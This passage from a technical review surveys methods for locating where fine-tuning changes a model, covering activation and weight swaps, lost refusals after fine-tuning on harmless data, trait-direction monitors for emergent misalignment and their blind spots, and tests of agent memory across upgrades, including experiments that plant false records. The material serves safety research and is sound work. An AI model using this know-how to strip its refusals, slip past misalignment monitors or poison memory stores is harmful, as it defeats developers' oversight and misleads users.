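If swapping in the same block from the matched control model lowers refusals from 90% to 75%, most of the block's effect comes from fine-tuning in general, not from the new domain. The block's share of the total shift is also unreliable when that shift is small. A 4-point error in S_swap changes the share by 13 percentage points when the total shift is 30 points, but by 80 when it is 5.

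### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In the example, changing only the block reproduces 60% of the shift, and changing everything else but not the block reproduces 80%. These add up to 140% because, for some requests, either change is enough to make the model comply.

The table shows invented refusal rates for three ways two blocks, A and B, might combine. In each case the original model's refusal rate is 90%, the adapted model's is 60%, and no other block has changed.

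| How the changes combine | Only A swapped in | Only B swapped in | Sum of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can be enough | 72% | 66% | 60% + 80% = 140% |
| Each needs the other | 87% | 87% | 10% + 10% = 20% |
| B works against A | 48% | 93% | 140% − 10% = 130% |

In the second case, a developer who tested blocks one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. Developers therefore need to test promising blocks together as well as separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that swapping several neighbouring layers at once gave a more pronounced result than swapping single layers. The third case is also realistic. *SLDR* (2026) distinguishes layers that increase refusal when strengthened from layers that decrease it.

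The share of the behaviour change that an activation swap accounts for tends to grow with depth, because a layer's complete activations contain the effects of all the layers before it. After the last layer, the share is nearly 100% wherever the change began, because the swapped activations already determine the output. The useful information is the depth at which the share jumps.

### Weights and activations point to different parts

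In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of swap between three Llama base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They swapped individual attention heads, which move information between tokens, and individual neurons, which process one token at a time. The behaviours they studied were following simple instructions that software can check, such as writing only in capital letters.

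For their main score, they extracted a direction from the tuned model's activations for each instruction, then measured how much of the gap between the two models each swap closed along that direction. On the capital-letters task, activation swaps identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight swaps identified mainly neurons in the early layers.

In tests of behaviour, disabling a few of the middle heads badly damaged the model's ability to follow the instruction, but copying those heads into the base model restored little of it. Disabling the early neurons did more damage, and copying them restored much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons probably create the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. An activation swap can therefore identify components that carry the signal but that fine-tuning barely changed, so swapping weights is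 a better way to find where training made the change.

No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set of early neurons made it collapse abruptly. This matches the second row of the table above, where each change depends on the other.

Testing every neuron is also slow, taking about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took under 30 seconds for either model. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 for the smaller model but only 49% for the larger. The estimate is good enough to draw up a shortlist, which the developer can then test with real swaps.

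*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports an even narrower location for the change. The study swapped activations between a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and its tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and swaps in the middle layers had the most effect. A LASSO regression then selected only layer 8 of 16. The evidence for the middle layers is stronger than the evidence for layer 8 in particular, because LASSO tends to keep only one of several closely related predictors, such as neighbouring layers.

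### How a model can recognise harm and still comply

These comparisons involve a base model and its chat version. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to domain adaptation in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

They then measured, at each layer, how strongly each model favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a helpful answer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. Beginning the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights, which also suggests that much of the mechanism for refusing had survived.

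Guo and colleagues swapped activations in both directions between the original and fine-tuned models and concluded that the final layer was the main cause. A swap after the final layer would reproduce the shift wherever it arose, so their conclusion is only as strong as the difference between that swap's effect and the effect of a swap after the previous layer. A separate measurement on the weights supports their conclusion. The safety loss became about 11 times more sensitive to small changes in one part of the final layer, while the loss on a science test became only 1.2 times more sensitive.

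*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) draws a similar distinction using probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. After fine-tuning, a probe for whether a request was harmful still scored 0.98, but the score collapsed for a probe for whether the model would refuse.

If a probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning, the model contains the information needed to tell them apart, but it may not still use that information to decide how to respond. Almost any capable model would contain this information, so the probe's success doesn't establish that the safety training is intact. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the requests remained easy to separate after damaging fine-tunes, but were almost as easy to separate in base models that had never had safety training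 (an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, against 0.95 to 0.98 for the safety-trained versions). Even a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84.

### Trait directions

A swap test locates the part of the network responsible for a change in behaviour. Trait directions show which traits the model is shifting towards, and checking them takes little enough compute to do repeatedly during training.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced one version, persona vectors, in 2025. As Lambert explains, the method starts with only a written description of a trait, such as malice. Software uses this description to collect answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the direction from one set to the other. Developers can steer with the vector, and they can also add it during fine-tuning so that the model can fit the data without moving in that direction itself.

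Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, combined seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that opposed it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They recorded activations at the last token before the answer, which gave 150 for each set of prompts. The resulting direction, scaled to length 1, is d.

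They used steering to choose a layer where adding the directions strongly changed the model's answers without making them incoherent. This shows that the directions can affect behaviour, but not that a particular fine-tune changed behaviour through them.

At each checkpoint, the fine-tuned model reads 115 neutral prompts, and the software computes

change along the trait = (h̄₁ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄₀ and h̄₁ are the average activations before and after fine-tuning. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives the distance moved along d. The seven distances go into a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

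| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One persona vector (malice) | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits matters, because seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The 468 test checkpoints came from only 36 training runs. Intervals that allow for this run from 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and from 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

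#### Harmless training moves the model too

In the strictest test, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reckless advice about extreme sports and, as a control, separately on sensible answers to the same questions. The reckless versions gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and the sensible versions less than 0.5%. Yet fine-tuning on the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as fine-tuning on the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen, so a developer who looked only at the distance might have discarded a harmless model. The full monitor, which also uses the pattern across the seven traits, wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless checkpoints and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

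The pattern is informative because the traits respond differently to the share of harmful data. In Kaplan's medical fine-tunes of Qwen, training on 75% harmful data moved the harmlessness reading as far as training on 100% did, but moved the honesty reading only two thirds as far.

The monitor works best under conditions similar to those it was developed in. When applied to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them at first, and 16.4% after the researchers refitted it with data from that model. It also couldn't reliably detect misalignment in models that were already misaligned when training began. It usually responded at the same checkpoint as the behavioural test, so it gave little advance warning. A developer could use it to decide which checkpoints need full testing, but it doesn't identify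 what caused the change.

### Weights that drift towards harm

The same idea works on weights. We can treat a model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training as a path through that space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed this path during fine-tuning on harmless data in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*.

They first trained two reference models from the starting model, one with DPO on safety data and the other with SFT on harmful data. Subtracting the starting weights from each model's weights gave a safety direction and a danger direction, respectively. A second danger direction, made with a different harmful dataset, behaved like the first. Moving the starting model's weights along the danger direction made it steadily less safe, and moving them along the safety direction made it steadily safer.

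Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and measured its progress along each direction at every step:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

Here θ₀ and θₜ are the weights at the start and after t steps, and V is the direction. Movement along the danger direction rose quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.0. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero throughout. Equal movements can evidently do very different amounts of damage, so a developer can't assume that a model that stayed safe after some movement towards danger will stay safe after a little more.

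The danger direction may partly measure what SFT does to any model, rather than danger. Wang and colleagues made it by SFT and the safety direction by DPO, and the Dolly run also used SFT, which could explain some of the shared movement. A third reference model, made by SFT on harmless answers to the same harmful requests, would show how much of the movement has nothing to do with harm. Removing the danger component from the final weights and checking whether refusals return would directly test whether that component suppresses them.

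*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect such drift. It argues that training itself breaks down the separation between harmless updates and the few directions that matter for safety. According to the paper, this separation is unstable, even though the space has so many dimensions that one might expect the updates to run at right angles to those directions.

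### New features, or old ones used differently?

Fine-tuning could give a model new concepts or change when it uses the ones it has. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues tested this in *Feature Drift* (2026) by training sparse autoencoders on six base models and applying them to the chat versions. The autoencoders' features described the chat models' activations nearly as well as the base models', leaving about 7 to 9 percentage points more of the variation unexplained. But on tokens where a base model's activations clearly differed from its chat version's, only 10% to 50% of the active features were the same.

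They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the 64 features from the base model's dictionary that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. Removing this combination cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Using the 64 features that responded most specifically in the base model instead left about 70% of responses safe. The two sets had only five features in common. Fine-tuning had apparently put existing features to a new use.

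The method is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because a dictionary learned from the base model can describe a new concept only as a mixture of old ones. The approximation's cosine similarity to the true refusal direction was also only 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. But the conclusion agrees with the crosscoder result that many apparently new chat features already existed in the base model. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* likewise found that SFT for reasoning reused shared features and suppressed some that only the base model had. A developer who searches only for new features could therefore miss most of what changed.

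### When the location is known in advance

A developer can decide before fine-tuning where the model may change, instead of searching for the change afterwards. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which one layer looks up values in a table of a million slots. Each token uses a few dozen slots per lookup, and they let fine-tuning change only the slots most specific to the new material.

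To choose them, the method scores each slot by

(share of this batch's lookups) × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. With N = 1,000, a slot that receives 5% of the lookups but appears in every ordinary batch scores 0.05 × log(1) = 0. A slot that receives 2% and appears in nine ordinary batches scores 0.02 × log(100.1) = 0.09. The first probably does general work, such as handling grammar, so the method leaves it alone. When the researchers updated every slot that a batch used, the model still forgot a great deal.

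They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, changing 500 slots for each. Forgetting showed up in the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, on a separate set called NaturalQuestions:

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions F1 |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

These falls are relative to the starting score. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the other two. It used a different optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes), but Lin and colleagues report that it still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same optimiser.

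A developer can log which slots each fact changed and keep copies of their old values, which makes a swap test simple. However, 1,000 updates of 500 slots each could change up to half the table. The effects may also spread beyond the new facts, because any later prompt that uses a changed slot may get a different answer. The evidence so far covers facts, not manner or refusals. Most existing models have no such table, though *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to pretrained models and again reports little forgetting.

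### Does finding the cause show where to repair it?

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful examples each, which nearly eliminated their refusals. They then inserted the original model's complete activations at one layer for every token of the answer. Refusals returned abruptly once the swap reached a certain depth, but activations from an unrelated harmless prompt did not restore them. Protecting the layers up to that depth therefore seems an obvious defence.

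The depth at which a swap restored refusals was repeatable, but freezing every layer up to that depth did not preserve refusals. When Lee and colleagues repeated the training with those layers frozen, refusals again fell almost to zero in all six models. In one Llama model, the depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. Training had produced the same behaviour by changing the layers that were not frozen.

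A swap tests where a finished model can recover, while the freezing defence tests what training does when it can't change the parts it usually changes. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hase and colleagues (2023) that the layer where tracing located a fact was not the best layer at which to edit it. The invented example at the start of this section has the same problem on a smaller scale. The block reproduced 60% of the shift by itself, but restoring it recovered only 6 of the 30 lost points.

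Freezing still made the models' answers less harmful when they no longer refused outright, often because the answers included legal or ethical warnings. When only 5% of the training examples were harmful, as might happen by accident, a Llama model with frozen layers kept refusing 74% to 92% of harmful requests and still learned its task, but this protection collapsed with larger shares of harmful data.

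A developer who suspects that certain layers cause the changed behaviour can test this as Lee and colleagues did, by repeating the fine-tune with those layers frozen and again with the same number of other layers frozen. If both versions retain refusals equally well, the benefit comes from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones are frozen.

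## How can each part of an agent's memory be tested separately?

Many agents keep a *memory store*, text or records that they consult in later sessions, and an agent's errors can come from this store as well as from its model's weights. A developer who fine-tunes or replaces the model usually keeps the old store, so the new model has to work from notes that the original model wrote.

Suppose a tenant tells a legal assistant in March that a court hearing is on 4 May, then mentions in April that it has moved to 11 May. A typical memory system handles this in five steps:

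1. Extract. A language model reads the conversation and picks out the date.
2. Store. Software saves the date, often with a vector that represents the meaning of the text.
3. Update. In April, the language model compares the new date with the stored one and decides whether to add a record, change one, delete one or do nothing.
4. Retrieve. When the tenant asks about the hearing, software searches the store and puts the best matches into the prompt.
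5. Answer. A language model replies, using the question and the retrieved records.

The *writer* is the model that extracts and updates memories, the *reader* answers questions, and the *embedder* computes the vectors. The same language model often serves as both writer and reader, so fine-tuning it can change several steps at once.

If the assistant wrongly answers "4 May", any of these steps could be at fault. The writer may have failed to save the new date, or saved it without removing the old one. The search may have returned only the March record, or the reader may have received both dates and used the wrong one.

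The evidence behind the answer may not reveal the fault either. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) replaced correct details in an agent's records with plausible wrong ones. In 97% of the wrong answers that followed, the agent quoted an altered record as its evidence. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* of a small model that overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking. Nothing in such a system would flag the error.

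### A separate score for each step

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, a benchmark first released in 2025, write the process as a chain of functions:

answer = A(R(U(E(D)), q), q)

E extracts memories from the dialogue D, U updates them, R retrieves the ones relevant to question q, and A answers it. An ordinary test compares only the final answer with the correct one. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) tests four abilities, including replacing outdated facts, but it also scores the agent's output as a whole.

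*HaluMem* therefore supplies correct results for the intermediate steps. Its conversations come from 20 invented users whose jobs, health and tastes change over time. The benchmark lists 14,948 memories that a system should store, marks the ones that replace an earlier memory, and includes 3,467 questions. Human annotators checked about half of the sessions and judged 95.7% of the items they saw to be correct.

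After each session, the evaluator compares the memory system's records with the list. It scores extraction by the share of listed memories that the system stored and the share of stored memories that the conversation supports. It also counts how many updates the system made correctly, made wrongly or missed, and sorts the system's answers into the same three groups. The table shows the results for conversations averaging 160,000 tokens per user.

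| System | Listed memories stored | Stored memories that were accurate | Updates made correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 54.7% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 53.0% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 35.3% |

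Four of the systems answered between 53% and 56% of the questions correctly, although their update scores ranged from 16% to 47%. Someone who saw only the last column would think them interchangeable. Chen and colleagues conclude that errors build up during extraction and updating and then carry over into the answers. (Several of them also worked on MemOS, the system with the best results.)

A score for one step can still mislead when read alone. The benchmark includes false statements that the assistant makes and the user never confirms. A good system should not store them, but a system that stores nothing would also score 100% on this test. When the conversations were padded with irrelevant material, to about a million tokens per user, Mem0's score for ignoring these statements rose from 57% to 88%, but it had almost stopped storing anything and saved only 3.2% of the listed memories.

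The update score also depends on extraction, because a system can't update a memory it never stored. To test updating alone, an evaluator could insert the correct March record by hand and then supply the April conversation. Retrieval affects the score too, because *HaluMem* looks for each updated memory among the ten records that the system's search returns. If the search fails, a correct update could count as missed. *HaluMem* has no separate score for retrieval.

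### Does writing or retrieval matter more?

*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested every combination of three ways of writing memories and three ways of retrieving them. The writing step kept the raw conversation in short chunks, extracted separate facts, or summarised each session. The search compared vectors, matched keywords, or combined both and had GPT-5.2 choose the best five results. GPT-5-mini then answered 1,540 questions about ten long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark.

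| Accuracy | Vector search | Keyword search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

Yuan and colleagues report that accuracy varied by 20 points across retrieval methods but by only 3 to 8 points across methods of writing to memory. The 20-point figure is the difference between the averages for combined search and keyword search. The range for writing is too narrow, because accuracy with keyword search differs by 13.3 points between extracted facts and summaries. Averaged over the three searches, the best and worst writing methods differ by about 6 points.

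The conclusion that retrieval matters more than writing also depends on including keyword search, which did badly with every kind of memory. Without keyword search, the average gap between retrieval methods shrinks to 3.8 points, while the gap between writing methods grows to 7.8. A developer choosing between the two better search methods would therefore gain more from choosing the right writing method.

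Yuan and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause. Retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, and failures to use a relevant record for only 4% to 8%. But the retrieval failures include cases where the writer had never stored the detail, so these figures can't separate writing failures from retrieval failures.

*Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method of writing memories can matter by changing one part of an existing system, LightMem, at a time. On LoCoMo, LightMem's answers scored 38.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones when it stored the user's exact words, but only 15.6 when it stored summaries. Removing filler words while keeping the original phrasing barely changed the LoCoMo score, to 38.6, but on another benchmark it reduced the share of answers containing the exact correct text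 from 26.0% to 10.7%. The effect of a writing method therefore depends on whether the questions ask for exact details.

### What happens to old memories when the model changes?

None of these experiments gives one model a store that another model wrote, which is the usual situation after an upgrade. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, created 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each. The answers are random codes, so a model can't know them from training or guess them, and software can mark them exactly without a judge model. The two models were Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and each history was stored in four formats:

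- the full transcript, which the reader processes from beginning to end;
- chunks of the transcript, of which a vector search returns eight;
- notes in ordinary language, which the writer must fit into about 131,000 characters;
- records with a fixed schema, in which the writer only fills in values, such as the date in "project A, deadline, date".

The first two formats keep the original text and need no writer, so they served as controls. For the other two, each model wrote its own store and then read both. The measure of what survives when model B takes over a store written by model A is

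retained performance = (accuracy of B on A's store − chance) / (accuracy of B on its own store − chance)

Chance performance is close to zero here. A value of 0.8 means that B does 80% as well with the inherited store as with one it wrote itself. Dividing by B's result with its own store keeps poor reading by B from being mistaken for damage to the inherited store.

| Format | Reader | Own store | Other model's store | Change in points |
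|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.62% | 47.53% | +9.91 |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.19% | 33.91% | −13.28 |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.56% | 84.45% | −0.11 |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.78% | 98.80% | +0.02 |

By these averages, Qwen performed about 72% as well with Llama's notes as with its own. Llama performed about 26% better with Qwen's notes than with its own.

Both models did better with Qwen's notes, so the main difference is in how well each model writes notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the passages needed to answer the questions, while Llama's longer notes kept only 64.5%. Averaged over both swaps, a model scores only about 1.7 points lower with the other model's notes than with its own. This average is a fair estimate of how much a model benefits from using its own notes, but it can't predict the effect of a particular upgrade.

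Goyal and Ray fixed four tests before they collected the main results, each for an effect larger than 5 points. Two tests failed. The first prediction was that notes would lose retained performance after a change of writer, averaged over both directions, and the second was that they would lose more than the fixed-schema records. The estimates were −1.47 and −1.51 points, slightly in the opposite direction. A large gain and a large loss cancelled out, so these results don't mean that notes survive an upgrade.

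The result for fixed-schema records is encouraging but easy to overstate. Goyal and Ray designed the schema around the kinds of events in their histories, so every fact had a place, whereas real conversations contain facts no one planned for. The models also used different methods to read the records and the notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

#### A half-finished change of embedder

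A new embedder places the same text at a different point in vector space, so vectors from the old and new embedders aren't directly comparable. Goyal and Ray upgraded an embedder and compared three search indexes over the same chunks, with the same readers. Accuracy was 42.6% with the old vectors, 54.5% with every chunk re-embedded, and 47.5% with only half re-embedded.

Accuracy with the half-finished index was therefore about 7 points lower than with the complete one, a gap larger than the 5-point threshold. But it was still 5 points higher than with the old index, so a developer who compared accuracy only before and after the change would see an improvement and might never notice that the migration was incomplete. The system gave no error message either, because both versions produce vectors with 1,024 numbers.

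Half of the full 11.9-point gain is about 6 points, so a gain of 5 is only a little less than we might expect from half the migration. The experiment is better evidence that the migration should be finished than that mixing the two kinds of vector does much extra harm.

#### Repair with and without the source

Goyal and Ray also had each model repair the notes it inherited, either by rewriting the notes alone or by writing new ones from the original history. A repair succeeded if it brought accuracy to at least 90% of what the model achieved with a store built for it from scratch.

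Rewriting the notes alone failed for all 48 histories in both directions. With the original history, Qwen succeeded for 34 of the 48, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama succeeded for none because it reached its output limit before finishing. On average, repair with the history was 8.9 points more accurate than repair without it, which passed the planned threshold. Recomputing the vectors for stored chunks succeeded every time and cost about one cent per history.

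Missing facts explain why Qwen couldn't repair Llama's notes, but not why Llama couldn't repair Qwen's. Llama had already done better with Qwen's original notes than with its own, so rewriting them apparently made them worse. In a separate test of rewriting for style, Llama dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites. A developer who tests a repair should therefore compare the repaired notes with the originals.

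### Dividing the lost accuracy

These experiments suggest a general design, in which the developer holds the history and the questions fixed and changes one part at a time:

- To test the reader, have the original and adapted models read the same store.
- To test the writer, have both models build a store from the same history, and give both stores to the same reader.
- To test the embedder, recompute the vectors and leave the text, the search settings and the reader unchanged.

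A matched control should go through the same tests, since any fine-tuning might affect how a model writes or reads notes. The component that writes notes deserves particular attention because its failures don't show in conversation. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model made format errors in 30% of its memory operations with one system, compared with 18% for GPT-4o mini. *CapTrack* found that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to keep to a format, so an adapted model might chat normally while failing to save information from the conversation.

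Once a swap has revealed a loss, the developer can find out which step is responsible by giving the reader progressively better evidence. Goyal and Ray ask each question three times. First the system works normally. Then the evaluator bypasses the search and supplies the stored item that should contain the answer. Finally, the evaluator supplies the original event from the history. The differences are

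retrieval loss = accuracy with the stored item − normal accuracy

writing loss = accuracy with the original event − accuracy with the stored item

reading loss = 100% − accuracy with the original event

The three losses add up to the total shortfall from 100%. For the notes, the shortfall was 58.4 points, with 46.7 from writing, 3.6 from retrieval and 8.1 from reading. For the chunks, it was 45.0 points, with 0.5 from writing, 36.4 from retrieval and 8.1 from reading. Whether writing or retrieval causes the larger loss therefore depends on the format of the memory.

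To find out what fine-tuning changed, the developer needs these figures for both the original and the fine-tuned model. For example, a company might fine-tune its assistant on tenancy law and keep the notes the original model wrote. The accuracies below are invented.

| Evidence supplied | Original model reads | Adapted model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the search returns | 74% | 60% |
| The correct note | 80% | 78% |
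| The original conversation | 94% | 92% |

For the adapted model, the retrieval loss is 78 − 60 = 18 points, the writing loss is 92 − 78 = 14 and the reading loss is 100 − 92 = 8, for a total of 40. The original model loses 6 points in retrieval, 14 in writing and 6 in reading, for a total of 26. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the assistant's score by 14 points, of which 12 come from retrieval, 2 from reading and none from writing.

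Writing notes accounted for the original model's largest loss, but it did not contribute to the change, so the developer should look at the search first. If the language model composes its own search queries, for example, it may now phrase them in legal terms that don't match the everyday language of the notes.

If the writing loss had grown instead, the more likely explanation would be that the adapted model had become worse at understanding notes. Less complete notes could not be the cause, because both models read the same ones. Goyal and Ray tested a related idea by having Qwen rewrite Llama's notes in its own style. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points, so unfamiliar style probably wasn't what made those notes hard to use.

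The three losses show where better evidence helps, but not necessarily what caused each error. Supplying only the correct note also removes every irrelevant record from the prompt, so the retrieval loss includes any confusion those records caused. The method also failed for the fixed-schema records. Readers did worse with isolated records than when they read the records in their normal way, so Goyal and Ray left that format out of the breakdown.

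### Tracing individual failures

The same kind of substitution can show which step caused an individual wrong answer. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang and colleagues examined 467 wrong answers about conversations with text and images. They replaced the output of one step at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer became correct. This traced 394 of the wrong answers to a step: 38% to answering, 34% to retrieval, 18% to writing and 10% to updating.

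A wrong answer may also become correct by chance when the agent tries again. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*, therefore reran each failed question on the unchanged system before supplying the correct evidence. On LoCoMo, 31% of 117 failures disappeared on the rerun, and another 34% remained even with the correct evidence. They could trace only 34% to extraction, retrieval or answering. On two other benchmarks, the traceable shares were 26% and 40%. These shares aren't directly comparable with those in *MemDoctor* because the systems and scoring differ. But a developer who skips the rerun will probably attribute some random errors to parts of the memory.

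Having a language model read the system's logs to find the fault is less reliable than making these substitutions. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people identify the earliest faulty operation that decided the outcome in each of 160 failures. The best automatic method, which used GPT-5.4 and was given the correct answer, picked the same operation 46% of the time. Such diagnoses can still be useful in bulk. When the researchers used them to choose which of Mem0's prompts to revise, Mem0's score on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Revising the prompts without the diagnoses lowered the score to 44.7%.

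### Does the test itself work?

Goyal and Ray checked their test on 12 separate histories before the main experiment. Accuracy had to fall to almost nothing when they removed the memory, recover when they supplied the correct evidence, and drop further as they corrupted more of the store. If a model still answers well without its memory, the questions don't test memory. If the correct evidence doesn't help, the fault may lie in the questions or the scoring.

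These checks exposed four bugs. One reused saved answers when the experiment called for fresh ones, which would have made the results look more consistent than they were. Another cut answers short. Goyal and Ray also confirmed that the two embedders produced different vectors. If both names had referred to the same model, upgrading from one to the other would have shown no loss.

The corruption check needs its own control, since any edit to the store can change later answers. Jiang and colleagues planted wrong details in records and, in a separate run, only reordered the sentences of the same records. The agent answered wrongly 45% of the time after the planted errors and 2% of the time after the reordering, so almost all of the damage came from the false details. The damage was 68 points when no other record held the correct fact and 10 points when one did, so an evaluator who corrupts one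 copy of a fact should check for other copies.

A null test for memory should rebuild the memory store as well as repeat the questions. In one system, Fang and colleagues found that rebuilding the store with unchanged code changed the outcome of 17% of the questions, about five times as many as answering twice from the same store. In another system, rebuilding made almost no difference beyond the randomness of the answers. A developer who builds only one store with the original model and one with the adapted model can't tell whether a difference comes from how the models write memories or from random variation between builds.

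The reader is also worth testing with the entire history whenever it fits in the prompt. A LoCoMo conversation has only about 20,000 tokens, so a memory system that does worse than the full text may be discarding useful information. In Goyal and Ray's study, with the full transcript, Llama answered 71% of questions correctly and Qwen 91%, but neither reached 57% with retrieved chunks.

The full test takes 160 questions, so Goyal and Ray tried a quick version with only 20. On held-out histories, its prediction of accuracy on the other 140 questions was off by 9 points on average. This is precise enough for stopping an upgrade that has ruined the memory, but the quick version could easily miss a loss of 5 points.

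## How does stored memory change an agent's behaviour?

An agent's behaviour can change over time even if its model's weights stay the same. As its memory store grows, the software retrieves different records for the same request, which changes the prompt and possibly the answer.

Many memory stores hold facts, such as the date of a hearing, as well as records of how the agent handled earlier tasks or lessons drawn from them. These records act as examples, and language models tend to follow the examples in their prompts. If an agent's behaviour shifts after a developer fine-tunes its model, either the new weights or the contents of the store could therefore explain the change.

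### Experience from other domains

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on six sets of programming tasks, from short puzzles to repairs in large code bases. For each set, the agent could retrieve only memories of the other five. The memories came in four formats. A trajectory is the raw list of commands and their results, and a workflow keeps only the reusable steps. A summary describes what the agent did and why it succeeded or failed. An insight states a general lesson without mentioning particular files.

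Without memory, an agent based on GPT-5-mini solved 52.3% of the tasks within three attempts. It solved 53.4% with stored trajectories, 53.8% with workflows, 54.6% with summaries and 56.0% with insights. The published scores imply about 490 tasks, so the agent solved about 18 more with insights than without memory. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 10 points for that gain, though comparing the results task by task would narrow it. Insights also raised two other models' scores, by 2.6 and 1.8 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

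The useful memories were mostly about how to work, such as inspecting the code first and writing a small test before submitting. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Using raw trajectories as memories lowered the agent's score on a set of command-line tasks from 31.5% to 27.0%. Some memories misled the agent because they resembled the new task but differed in an important way. In one case, it applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ project. Other memories made it trust a superficial check too much, or led it to apply a good practice where it didn't belong.

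Kim and colleagues also gave some agents memories from another model. The table shows the average share of tasks solved in one attempt on three of the six sets.

| Model doing the tasks | No memory | Another model's memories | Its own memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5% | 51.8% (DeepSeek V3.2), 52.8% (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6% | 50.1% (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2% | 41.3% (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3% |

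Memories from another model helped in every case, though sometimes barely. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek did better with their own memories than with another model's, but Qwen3-Coder did not.

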